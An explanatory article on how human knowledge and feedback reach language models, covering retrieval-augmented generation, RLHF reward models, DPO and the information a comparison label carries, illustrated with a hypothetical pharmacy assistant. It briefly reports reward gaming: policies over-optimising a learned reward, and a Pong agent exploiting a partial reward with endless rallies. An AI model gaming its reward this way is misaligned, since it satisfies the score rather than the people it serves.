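# People as a source of knowledge for AI systems: human feedback, human retrieval and their limits

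## What people can give an AI system, and where it goes

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Most of what it can state correctly comes from documents. But some facts have never been written down, and documents don't settle some questions, such as which of two correct answers is more helpful. Developers turn to people for these. When people repeatedly supply answers, judgements or approvals while a system is in training or in use, the arrangement is usually called human-in-the-loop.

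In a hypothetical hospital, the pharmacy runs an assistant built on a language model. A ward nurse tells it that the pharmacy has run out of drug A, which the local protocol names, and asks whether the protocol allows drug B instead. The written protocol does not mention B. One senior pharmacist knows the answer because she was in the meeting where the protocol committee agreed to allow B, but only for adults with normal kidney function. Nobody recorded this in the minutes, so the assistant can be right only by luck until something she knows gets into the system.

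### Weights and context

A model's weights are the numbers that turn incoming text into a prediction. A large model has billions of them, and training sets their values. In pretraining, the program predicts the next word in a passage from a huge collection of text, compares its prediction with the actual next word, and adjusts the weights slightly to make that word more likely. The model learns facts as well as grammar this way, because a good prediction after "The capital of Peru is" has to be "Lima". Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller set of text chosen for a purpose, such as hospital guidelines or questions paired with good answers.

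*AI Meets Brain* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of memory in AI systems, calls the knowledge stored in a model's weights "parametric memory" and lists its weaknesses. This memory includes nothing from after training ended. It also stores facts as probabilities rather than records, so a model with little evidence can still produce a fluent falsehood, usually called a hallucination.

The context is the text a model receives when it produces an answer, including the question, the earlier conversation, and any instructions or pasted documents. Processing this text does not change the model's weights, so nothing remains after the conversation ends unless the surrounding software saves the text and supplies it again. Liang and colleagues note that by late 2025 leading models accepted contexts of around a million tokens (a token is a word or part of one), but long contexts take a lot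 of computation to process, and models tend to make less use of information in the middle.

People can give a language model knowledge in only two ways, by changing its parameters (the weights) or by altering its prompt. *Dynamic Retriever for In-Context Knowledge Editing via Policy Optimization* (2025) defines modifying a language model in the same terms.

### Facts and judgements

The pharmacist can supply two different things. The first is the fact that the committee allowed B for adults with normal kidney function, which is true or false whatever the assistant produces. The second is a judgement about the assistant's outputs. If she sees two accurate draft replies to the nurse and prefers the one that opens with the kidney exception, her preference gives information about what a good reply looks like but adds nothing about the protocol.

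*RAGOps* (Xu, Weytjens and colleagues, 2025), a guide to running systems that look things up, makes a similar distinction. It describes human feedback as a subjective signal that helps a system match people's values and preferences. It treats specialists' undocumented knowledge separately, as something a system may need to fetch, such as what the columns of a proprietary data table mean or how to read a legal clause under new legislation.

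Facts and judgements differ in how easily they can be reused. The next nurse with the same question can use the fact unchanged, but a preference between two drafts is of little further use until something generalises from it to drafts nobody has compared. Developers therefore usually use judgements in training, often through a reward model, a second model that learns to score outputs as people would.

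If the pharmacist writes the ideal reply (a demonstration) or edits a poor draft (a correction), her text conveys both the fact and her standards. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) groups demonstrations and corrections as "instructional" feedback. It defines a correction as a change that makes the corrected behaviour better than the original, so every correction also implies a comparison between the two.

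People cannot always say what they know. *Constraint-Driven Context Engineering* (2026) uses the old distinction between explicit knowledge, which a person can articulate and document, and tacit knowledge, which lies in experience and skill. The committee's decision is explicit, even though no document records it, because the pharmacist could state it in one sentence if asked. Her sense that a particular patient is a bad candidate for the switch may be tacit. She might sort twenty cases correctly but be unable to write the rule, and her judgements on those cases can then convey something that a request for facts would miss.

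### Retrieval-augmented generation

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is the standard way to give a model facts that its weights lack. Lewis, Perez and colleagues named it in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020). The basic version has four steps.

1. Query: a user's question arrives, and software converts it into a form suitable for searching.
2. Search: a retriever compares the query with a collection of passages and picks the closest few.
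3. Insertion: the software places those passages in the model's context, next to the question.
4. Generation: the model produces an answer from the question and the passages together.

Lewis and colleagues cut a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words. One neural network turned each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that places texts with similar content near each other, and another did the same for the question. The retriever took the passages whose vectors best matched the question's, typically five or ten. The generator then worked from each passage in turn, and the system combined the results, giving more say to passages with better retrieval scores:

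p(answer | question) ≈ Σ p(passage | question) × p(answer | question, passage)

with the sum running over the retrieved passages. Many later systems skip this sum and paste the best few passages into one prompt. The preparation has stayed much the same. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) describes the form common today: extract the text, split it into chunks, convert the chunks into vectors, store them in a database built for vector search. It contrasts this with "agentic" RAG, in which the system calls on web search, enterprise search or database queries as tools. Either way a reader can check the answer against the passages behind it.

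One experiment in the 2020 work shows how much the system's knowledge depends on the text it retrieves. Lewis and colleagues listed 82 political offices that had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018. They asked the same model, with its weights unchanged, who held each office, once using a 2016 copy of Wikipedia and once using a 2018 copy. With the matching copy, the system correctly named 70% of the 2016 leaders and 68% of the 2018 leaders. With the wrong year's copy, those figures fell to 12% and 4%. The weights also contribute some knowledge, since on one set of questions the system got 11.8% right when no retrieved passage contained the answer.

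None of this helps the nurse yet, because the search runs over documents and no document contains the committee's decision. At best, the retriever returns the old protocol, which doesn't mention drug B. A model given that protocol may well answer with a confident "no".

### Three destinations for one answer

If somebody asks the pharmacist and she replies, her reply can go into the context for that one answer, the knowledge store (the searchable collection of documents and saved answers behind a RAG system), or the model's weights. A saved answer affects the model only when a search finds it and inserts it into the context, but in practice the store behaves like a separate place.

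**Context.** The nurse has to wait for the pharmacist to reply, which could take two minutes or until Monday. The answer is then available only in that conversation, so a nurse on another ward who asks the same thing that night doesn't benefit from it. But if the pharmacist misspoke, she can correct herself in the next message, and the system keeps no copy of the mistake that could mislead anyone else.

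**Knowledge store.** The first nurse waits just as long for an answer, but later nurses wait only for a search. The system can use the stored answer only for questions where the retriever finds it. If the committee reverses itself in March, somebody edits the entry and the next search returns the new rule. Lewis and colleagues noted that people can read and rewrite their system's memory because it consists of plain text. A mistaken entry misleads every nurse whose question retrieves it until somebody notices.

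Adding an answer to the model's **weights** means waiting for the next round of training, testing and release, which is too late for tonight's patient. After that, the model can give the answer without a search to everyone who uses it. If the vendor shares one model among hospitals, it may give this pharmacy's rule to another whose committee decided otherwise. Correction is also hardest in the weights, because there is no entry to edit. Developers have to train the model again, which Liang and colleagues say is expensive and risks "catastrophic forgetting", in which new training damages what the model had learned before.

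It is also less certain that the answer arrives at all. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge*, gave three open models of about 7 billion weights the same new material, Wikipedia's accounts of events in 2024, by different routes, and then set them multiple-choice questions with four options. These are the results for one of the models, Mistral-7B, where guessing would score about 25%:

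| How the model got the new material | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Not at all | 27.6% |
| Fine-tuning on the raw text | 32.0% |
| RAG | 65.4% |
| Fine-tuning on questions and answers | 81.3% |

Fine-tuning on raw text barely improved results. The last row is in a sense a win for storing knowledge in the weights, but the training questions covered the same events as the test questions and came in the same format. To get that result, a hospital would first have to turn the pharmacist's one sentence into a set of training questions. The models are also old and small by current standards, so the ranking of the methods is more informative than the exact percentages.

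In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) taught a small model invented capitals of invented countries in the form "The capital of X is Y". The model then completed that sentence almost perfectly, but when the same request was written as a list item, "- Capital of X:", it produced the right city 0.0% of the time. Four times as much training did not help. A second model had the same training on the new capitals but had earlier seen other facts in five different forms, and it scored 97.7% on the list item. The first model had therefore stored the facts, but whether it could produce them depended on how the request was worded.

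The largest model in these experiments had about 1.5 billion weights. Varied earlier training closed the gap, so it is probably narrower in a commercial assistant, whose training included questions in many forms before anyone fine-tuned it on pharmacy rules. Still, a hospital that fine-tunes an assistant on the sentence "B may replace A in adults with normal kidney function" should not assume that the assistant will recall the rule when a nurse types "out of A, ok to give B?"

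The trade-offs look different for judgements. The pharmacist's preference for replies that open with the exception can also go into the context, as an instruction. In their survey *Interactive Natural Language Processing*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) distinguish user prompts, which steer the conversation and generally leave the weights unchanged, from feedback such as scores and rankings, which is used to update them. Steering by prompt can take many attempts, and the user has to start over next time. If the preference is saved as a note, a search may never return it, because the next question is about a different drug and doesn't match the note. Training would spread the preference to questions about any drug, which is a hazard for a local rule but the main reason to train on a general standard of good replies.

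### Loops, one-off datasets and stop buttons

Nearly all the text used to build a language model came from people, so using human-written text is not enough to make a system human-in-the-loop. Wang and colleagues count a person as "in the loop" when that person actively takes part in training or running the model, and an earlier definition they quote requires developers to integrate human feedback "continuously". People wrote every word of the Wikipedia copy that Lewis and colleagues searched, but the system could not ask an editor a question. Likewise, if the hospital had paid pharmacists to write 500 questions and answers last year and then closed the project, the assistant would have a dataset but no way to ask the one pharmacist who knows about drug B.

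Oversight that only approves or stops an action can control an AI system without giving it any lasting information. Suppose the assistant drafts a substitution order and the pharmacist must press "approve" or "stop" before it goes out. If the software uses her click to release or block that order and then discards it, the system is no better informed than before and may draft the same bad order tomorrow.

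Her click can supply knowledge as well, provided the system keeps it and interprets it. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, worked out how for robots. Switching a robot off looks like a very poor signal, a single bit. They treat it as a choice between two courses of action: the robot halts where it is, or it carries on with what it was about to do. Write r for how good a course of action is by the person's own lights. The model of her behaviour is then

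P(stop) = exp(β × r(halt)) / [exp(β × r(halt)) + exp(β × r(continue))]

where β measures how closely her choices track r. If halting is better by 2 units and β is 1, she stops the robot about 88% of the time. A learner can run this backwards: she stopped it, so halting was probably better. Leaving the robot alone is evidence in the other direction, and so, by extension, is an approval. The approach is still in use; *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) models demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and "off" within the same framework.

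Moving from robots to drug orders is an extrapolation, and it could go wrong in two ways. If β in the formula is zero, the probability of stopping is 50% whatever the order contains, and the click carries no information. A pharmacist who approves everything by reflex at the end of a shift is a similar case, because her approvals do not depend on the orders. The system could also be wrong about which options she had in mind, a risk that Jeon and colleagues acknowledge for any choice whose alternatives stay implicit. For example, she may have stopped the order because a colleague had already sent one, in which case a system that interprets her click as "B is not an acceptable substitute" learns something false.

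Even a careful click only ranks two courses of action, without showing whether the problem was the drug, the dose or the patient. If the pharmacist adds an explanation ("not with her kidney function"), the system receives a fact as well as a judgement, and somebody has to decide which of the three destinations the fact should go to.

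## How human comparisons train a model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the usual way to use choices like the pharmacist's, between two draft replies to the nurse, to judge replies that nobody has compared. Annotators are people who write, label or compare outputs to produce training data. In RLHF, they choose between outputs, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. Developers then train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Researchers call this language model the policy because it amounts to a rule for choosing what to write.

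Most later work follows OpenAI's version of the method, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They applied it to GPT-3, a language model whose largest version had 175 billion weights, and named the result InstructGPT. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, still presents the same sequence of steps as the standard one.

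### Demonstrations, samples and comparisons

The first step is supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on answers written by people. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, who wrote good answers to prompts such as "List five ideas for how to regain enthusiasm for my career", and fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts. The resulting model tries to answer a request, whereas the original GPT-3 often just continued the text.

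Good demonstrations are expensive to collect. Liu and colleagues point out that people often find it much easier to compare two replies than to write an ideal one. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) explain in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* that training a model to imitate demonstrations also fails to distinguish important errors, such as invented facts, from unimportant ones, such as choosing a different synonym. An assistant trained to imitate the pharmacist could be penalized as much for writing "renal" where she wrote "kidney" as for naming the wrong drug.

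The fine-tuned model next produces several outputs for the same prompt. It picks each token at random according to the probabilities it predicts, so the outputs differ. In the InstructGPT project, annotators saw between four and nine outputs at once and ranked them from best to worst. A ranking of K outputs contains K(K − 1)/2 comparisons, so four outputs give 6 comparisons and nine give 36. The team collected rankings for about 33,000 prompts.

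Those 36 comparisons are less informative than 36 separate ones because they all concern the same few texts. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the comparisons into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data, meaning that it fitted its training examples but did worse on new ones. Processing all the comparisons from one prompt together prevented this.

### From choices to scores

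The reward model usually begins as a copy of the fine-tuned language model. Developers replace its last layer, which produces next-token predictions, with one that outputs a single number, the score for a given prompt and output. The reward model can be much smaller than the policy. Ouyang and colleagues used one with 6 billion weights throughout, partly because training a 175-billion-weight reward model could be unstable.

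Annotators never supply a correct score for the reward model to copy. They supply choices, so training needs a formula that connects scores to choices. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(x, A)) / [exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B))] = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B))

Here x is the prompt, A and B are two outputs, and r(x, A) is the score of A for that prompt. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) converts any number into a probability. The formula has the same form as the stop-button formula for robots, with two texts in place of two courses of action. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares it to the Elo system in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

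Suppose the reward model gives the pharmacist's first draft 1.2 and the second 0.4. The difference is 0.8, and σ(0.8) is about 0.69, so the model predicts a 69% chance that she prefers the first. Training compares this prediction with her actual choice by means of a loss, a number that is larger the worse the prediction was:

loss = −ln σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

where y_w is the output the annotator preferred, y_l is the one she rejected, and ln is the natural logarithm. If she preferred the first draft, the loss is −ln 0.69, or about 0.37. If she preferred the second, it is −ln 0.31, or about 1.17. Training adjusts the reward model's weights to make the average loss over all comparisons as small as possible.

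Each adjustment tends to raise the preferred output's score and lower the other's. The size of the adjustment grows with the probability the model assigned to the wrong choice, which is 0.31 in the first case and 0.69 in the second. A comparison that the model already predicts correctly and with confidence therefore changes it very little.

The prediction depends only on the difference between the two scores, so scores of 101.2 and 100.4 give the same prediction as 1.2 and 0.4. A score therefore has no meaning on its own, and developers have to set the zero point by convention. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that the human demonstrations averaged zero.

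The formula also assumes that every output has one underlying score and that annotators' choices vary randomly around it. This assumption fails when annotators consistently want different things. Even for a single annotator, the formula is slightly unrealistic because it predicts almost no mistakes when two outputs' scores are far apart. Christiano and colleagues allowed for such mistakes by assuming a 10% chance that the person had answered at random.

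### Training the policy on the scores

The next stage needs no annotators. Ouyang and colleagues took about 31,000 unlabelled prompts. The policy wrote a reply to each, the reward model scored it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changed the policy's weights to make high-scoring replies more likely. The usual algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how far each update can move the policy. Ordinary training by small corrections doesn't work here because text is made of discrete tokens, so the score doesn't vary smoothly with the choice of token.

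Simply maximising the score is risky. The reward model has learned from a limited set of outputs, and the policy may drift towards unusual ones that score well without being any better, a failure known as over-optimisation. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting point. The full objective is to choose the policy π that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

E means the average over prompts x from the training set and outputs y that the policy writes for them. π(y|x) is the probability that the policy answers prompt x with output y. π_ref(y|x) is the same probability for the reference policy, normally a frozen copy of the model after supervised fine-tuning. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of ln[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] over the policy's own outputs. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as the new one favours outputs that the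 old one would rarely produce. The number β sets how much reward a given amount of drift has to earn. (It is unrelated to the β in the stop-button formula.)

In practice the software applies the penalty to each output, so the policy trains on r(x, y) − β × ln[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]. If the policy has become 20 times as likely as the reference policy to write the draft that scored 1.2, the logarithm is ln 20, or about 3. With β at 0.1, the penalty is about 0.3, which lowers the draft's reward to about 0.9.

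Stiennon and colleagues use the penalty to discourage the policy from collapsing into a single kind of answer and to keep its outputs close to those the reward model was trained on. The penalty does not preserve all of the model's earlier abilities. InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on some public tests, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation, and Ouyang and colleagues greatly reduced these losses by mixing in some ordinary next-token training.

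### Backflips, summaries and InstructGPT

Christiano and colleagues, then at OpenAI and DeepMind, developed the method on simulated robots and Atari games. Their agents never saw the game score. A person watched two clips of the agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one. Each choice took three to five seconds on average. The reward model and the agent both trained while the person answered. On eight robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons performed nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. Human comparisons were typically only slightly less effective than artificial ones computed from that reward.

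The Atari games were harder. The agents improved on most of the seven games with 5,500 human comparisons per game, and on some they did as well as agents trained on the score. On Qbert the agent never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing to judge.

In the best-known result, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips, landing upright each time, from about 900 comparisons given in less than an hour. It had no reward function for backflips. The researchers made the comparisons themselves and judged success by watching the videos, so the result is a demonstration rather than a measurement. It does show the appeal of comparisons, since most people can recognise a good backflip but very few could control a robot's joints to perform one.

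In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues applied human comparisons to language, using English summaries of Reddit posts. They collected and released 64,832 comparisons between summaries. To test their models, they asked annotators to choose between a model's summary and the one the post's author had written. Annotators preferred the model's summary 61% of the time when the model had 1.3 billion weights and was trained with feedback, and 43% of the time when it was ten times that size but trained only to imitate human summaries.

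Part of this gain came from length, since the feedback-trained models wrote longer summaries. Correcting for length cut their preference rate by about 5 percentage points, but the larger feedback-trained model, with 6.7 billion weights, was still preferred about 65% of the time. The models also did well on news articles, which they had never trained on, and came close to the quality of the human-written reference summaries.

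InstructGPT extended the method to whatever customers typed into OpenAI's system. Annotators preferred the outputs of its 1.3-billion-weight version to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights. When the two models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time (±3 points), and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples of good behaviour. On tasks such as summarising, where the answer should use only information from the supplied text, InstructGPT made up information in 21% of cases and GPT-3 in 41%.

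These comparisons with GPT-3 reflect the combined effect of the demonstrations and the rankings. A better test of the rankings is the comparison with the 175-billion-weight model trained on demonstrations alone, in which annotators preferred InstructGPT 73.4% of the time. Annotators who had produced none of the training data showed similar preferences, so the gain did not come only from matching the tastes of the original 40.

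The reward models behind this were fairly rough. When Ouyang and colleagues trained them on four groups of annotators and tested them on a fifth, they predicted the fifth group's choices correctly 69.6% of the time. No model could have scored 100%, because annotators disagree with one another. Still, the policy seems to have improved a good deal by training on these imperfect scores.

### Doing without the reward model

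RLHF as described so far trains one model to score another's outputs, then runs a reinforcement learning algorithm that needs careful tuning. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that the same comparisons can train the policy directly. Its method, DPO, can be derived in four steps from the objective with the KL penalty.

1. For any reward r, the policy that maximises the objective has a known form: π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x). It takes the reference policy's probability for each output and multiplies it by an amount that grows with the reward. Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to 1.
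2. Solving for the reward gives r(x, y) = β × ln[π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β × ln Z(x). So a reward determines a best policy, and a policy determines the reward for which it would be best, up to a constant for each prompt.
3. Nobody can calculate Z(x) in practice, because it is a sum over every possible text. But the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two outputs' rewards for the same prompt. Z(x) is the same for both, so it cancels.
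4. What remains is a loss that contains only the policy in training, π, and the reference policy:

loss = −ln σ(β × ln[π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β × ln[π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)])

This is the reward-model loss with the policy's own probabilities in place of the scores. At the start of training, the policy and the reference are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss on every pair is −ln 0.5, or 0.69. For the two drafts with scores of 1.2 and 0.4, if β is 0.4 and the reference policy is equally likely to write either, step 1 implies that the best policy writes the first draft exp(0.8/0.4), or about 7.4, times as often as the second. With that ratio, the difference inside the brackets of the DPO loss is 0.8, so the loss is 0.37, the same as the reward-model loss for this pair.

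Each DPO update makes the preferred output more likely and the rejected one less likely, with the largest changes for pairs that the policy currently ranks the wrong way round. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting. In their tests on summarisation, short dialogues and controlling the sentiment of text, DPO matched or beat PPO with models of up to 6 billion weights. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) credits the method with making training simpler and more stable.

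Annotators do the same work under either method, so *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), which examines what role their judgements ought to play, applies almost all of its analysis to DPO as well. The two methods are mathematically equivalent only at the optimum. With a limited number of comparisons, they can lead to different policies. In its basic form, DPO learns only from the outputs in its dataset, whereas PPO keeps generating and scoring new ones.

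### Why annotators have to keep comparing

Comparisons cover only the outputs that annotators saw. Suppose the assistant learned from the first batch that its replies to the nurse should mention kidney function. A month later, every draft mentions it, and the drafts differ in how they explain the dose. The old labels contain almost no information about which explanation is better, so the reward model has to extrapolate.

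Christiano and colleagues tried collecting all their comparisons at the start of training. On Pong, where a player scores by getting the ball past the opponent, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any. It then played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of moves. The reward model had learned only part of the goal from the early clips, and the agent optimised that part.

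Language models give a similar result. *Investigating on RLHF methodology* (2024) describes a reward model trained on comparisons between answers from several well-known models, including GPT-4 and Llama. The reward model agreed with human assessors only 56% of the time on pairs of answers from the model its developers wanted to train, compared with 50% for random guessing. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a review, explains why this problem grows as the policy improves. The reward model learned from the early policy's outputs, which mostly deserve low scores, so it is less reliable when scoring the better outputs that the improved policy produces.

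The remedy is to collect new comparisons from annotators. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) calls its procedure "iterated online RLHF". The developers train the best policy they can, have crowdworkers compare its outputs, add the new comparisons to the old ones, and train new reward models and policies on the mixture. According to *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), both this project and Meta's Llama 2 followed a roughly weekly cycle. RLHF may make a policy's outputs less varied, which would make later rounds less informative.

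*Llama 2* (2023) reports collecting more than a million comparisons in total, in 14 weekly batches. As the model improved, annotators marked far more pairs as nearly equal and far fewer as clearly different, since they were choosing between two good answers. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds, with harder prompts each time. Its developers trained the reward model on every comparison collected so far but used only the latest batches for DPO. They also threw out pairs whose responses were too similar.

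*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of why fresh outputs help. It is based on "coverage", roughly how well the outputs available for comparison represent those that the ideal policy would write. If all the outputs come from the starting policy, poor coverage slows learning throughout. If each round instead uses outputs from the current policy, an update that brings the policy closer to the ideal also makes the next batch more informative, and the error falls exponentially with the number of rounds. The proof assumes a simplified kind of policy, large enough batches and annotators who follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly.

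Kim and colleagues also ran the comparison on Llama 3 8B, an open model. They scored each version by how often an automated judge preferred it to GPT-4 Turbo, correcting for length. The starting model scored 32.0%. DPO on a fixed set of outputs raised that to 41.3%, and DPO with new outputs in each of three rounds reached 45.4%. An existing reward model did all the labelling, so the experiment shows the value of new outputs but not whether the gain would justify paying people to judge them.

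### Comparisons in current post-training

In recent recipes for post-training (everything developers do to a model after pretraining), RLHF is one source of reward among several. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) lists it beside verifiable rewards, which come from an automatic check, such as a known answer to a maths problem, and rubric rewards, which come from a language model that grades a response against a list of written criteria. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* still calls RLHF the dominant technique for aligning language models with human goals and values.

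*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) trains a reasoning model through a series of reinforcement learning stages, starting with RLHF. That stage focuses on helpfulness, harmlessness and human preferences more broadly. The developers removed mathematics and competitive programming prompts from it because they expected the reward model to be less reliable there than the automatic checks used later. In an early experiment, leaving the maths prompts in had lowered the score on AIME25, a set of competition problems, by 2%. That is a small effect on a test of 30 problems, but it is consistent with the general reasoning that a learned prediction of human preferences adds little where software can check the answer.

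Training called RLHF no longer always involves new human comparisons. In *Rufus-Air* (2026), a recipe built on open data, the term means reinforcement learning against a learned reward model, which the developers took ready-made from another project. They used 75,815 prompts from HH-RLHF, a public collection of human comparisons, but not the human preferences. The reward model supplied every reward in this final stage of training, which deals with open-ended quality, where no automatic check exists. *Rufus-Air* warns that the scores are noisy and that a higher score does not always mean a better response.

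Human comparisons play a much larger part in training the chat characters that Meta offers on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the underlying model, developed between January 2024 and September 2025. A conversation with an invented character has no right answer to check, so after each release, trained annotators ranked pairs of responses by how engaging they were. A reward model trained on those rankings supplied the main reward for the next version. In each cycle, the team combined supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning.

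Meta also had millions of real conversations, and its engineers tried training models on them to predict what users would do next, such as sending another message or reacting with a thumbs-up. They found these signals noisy even after heavy filtering. They used only two of the signals, to help select examples for fine-tuning, and relied mainly on the annotators, whose data they could control.

Seven of the eight versions released to the public increased engagement in week-long trials against the previous baseline, by as much as 19.4% on a measure of engagement depth. Several things changed between versions, so the gains can't all be credited to the comparisons, and more engagement is not necessarily better for the user. Nie and colleagues also filtered the annotators' choices. They removed pairs whose responses differed too much in length or number of emojis, because a reward model can learn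 to score long, emoji-filled replies highly when annotators had preferred them for other reasons.

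## What a human judgement can teach

Suppose the pharmacist compares two draft replies to the nurse, one that refuses drug B and one that allows it for adults with normal kidney function. She prefers the second, and after enough training the assistant gives that reply by itself. No document contains the rule in that reply. The assistant had already written it in a draft, probably by luck, before she gave any feedback, and her choice only made that draft more likely than the others.

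The argument that feedback mostly selects in this way, and adds little new knowledge, has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A comparison carries at most one bit, the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question.
2. Training can reward the policy only for outputs that it produces.
3. So most of the factual content in a trained model's replies must come from elsewhere, mainly from pretraining.

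The conclusion is largely right for facts, although both premises need qualifying. It is less secure for abilities.

### How many bits a label carries

A comparison label with two possible values carries at most one bit, so 50,000 comparisons carry at most 50,000 bits, or 6,250 bytes. That is roughly the size of a thousand words of plain English text.

Annotators also make mistakes, which lowers the limit. Suppose that either output is equally likely to be the better one and that each label is right with probability p. Then each label carries

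I(p) = 1 + p × log₂ p + (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

bits about which output is better. If p is 0.75, this comes to 1 − 0.311 − 0.5, or about 0.19 bits. At that rate 50,000 labels carry about 9,400 bits, or 1.2 kB. A label that is right 90% of the time carries 0.53 bits, and one that is right half the time carries none.

Rankings carry more information, though less than the number of comparisons suggests. The annotators for InstructGPT ranked up to nine outputs at once, and ranking nine outputs gives 36 pairwise comparisons. These would carry up to 36 bits if they were independent, but someone who ranks A above B and B above C has already ranked A above C. Nine outputs have 362,880 possible orders, so a ranking without ties carries at most log₂ 362,880, or about 18.5 bits. Even if all 33,000 prompts had nine outputs and every ranking was perfect, the whole collection would carry about 76 kB.

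The formula also assumes that labels are equally reliable for every pair. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models the probability that an annotator prefers A as

P(A preferred to B) = σ(default + attention × difference in quality)

where the difference in quality is the one she would find after careful study, and the default covers habits such as favouring a familiar format. Annotators may split evenly over two replies because the replies are equally good, or because one contains a serious error that is hard to spot. The labels look the same in both cases. When attention is low, the information in a label falls with the square of attention, so annotators who pay half as much attention need to supply about four times as many labels to settle the same question.

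Xing also analysed a dataset in which 25 people made 31,854 choices between two rotated bars, picking the one closer to a target angle. Each choice carried 0.33 bits about which bar was closer and 0.0001 bits about how much closer it was. The time people took to choose, which annotation projects could easily record, carried 0.035 bits about how much closer it was. Judging bars is very different from judging medical advice, so the figures may not transfer, but they show how little a single choice can reveal about the size of a difference.

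The one-bit limit applies only to the label. If the policy wrote both outputs, the texts add no outside facts. But if a person or a more capable model wrote the preferred output, DPO directly raises the probability of that text, so the pair works partly as a demonstration. A reward model can also contribute knowledge that the annotators did not supply, because it starts as a pretrained language model and may already have learned things that the policy did not.

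### Outputs the policy never writes

DPO starts from a formula that multiplies each of the reference policy's probabilities, so an output with probability zero stays at zero. Language models give every text some probability, however small, so the second premise is about how likely an output is rather than whether it is possible.

Suppose one draft in a million gives the correct rule about drug B, that draft scores 1.2 while every other draft scores 0, and β in the KL penalty is 0.1. The formula multiplies the rule's probability by exp(1.2/0.1), or about 163,000, so the best policy would give the correct rule about 14% of the time. But PPO learns only from outputs that the policy samples. If a run sampled 100,000 replies to the nurse's question, there would be about a 10% chance that at least one contained the rule, so training would probably never find that policy.

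Related knowledge makes a correct draft much more likely. The assistant has read about many drugs that depend on kidney function, so the exception might appear in one draft in 50, and a few rounds of comparisons could then make it appear more often. Comparisons are much less likely to teach the assistant the on-call pharmacist's ten-digit phone number, which the pharmacist could write down in a few seconds. The number has ten billion possible values, and nothing the assistant learned in pretraining makes the right one more likely.

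Abilities can be different, as with the simulated robot that learned to do backflips. It could not do one at the start, and about 900 comparisons carry at most 900 bits, or 113 bytes, which seems far too little to specify how each joint should move. The comparisons supplied the goal, and the robot learned the movements by practising in a simulator, where it could find out what each one did. Feedback can therefore lead to a new ability if the policy can explore and its surroundings supply the missing information. A language model can get similar information about programming by running code, but the hospital assistant cannot find out what a committee decided by trial and error.

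### Why a few kilobytes can be enough

A model that learned French in pretraining needs very little information to start answering in French. It only has to learn which language to use, since the vocabulary and grammar are already in its weights. That information would be useless to a model that has never seen French. The number of bits needed to change a model's behaviour depends on what it can already do, and a pretrained model can do a lot that it doesn't do by default.

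*LIMA* (2023) is the best-known evidence for this. It reports that fine-tuning a strong pretrained model on 1,000 carefully chosen examples gave competitive replies to a wide range of prompts. It also proposes the "superficial alignment hypothesis", that a language model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and later training teaches it which style and format to use with people. *LIMA* also reports that the examples took a lot of mental effort to write, and that the model was less robust than commercial ones, since an adversarial prompt or an unlucky sample could produce a weak reply.

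"Knowledge" and "abilities" are vague terms, and critics of the hypothesis read them differently. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) replaces them with a measure, the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task when it has access to the model's weights. Such a program might contain a compressed prompt, compressed training examples or a small set of extra weights. If a short program is enough, most of what the task requires was already in the model.

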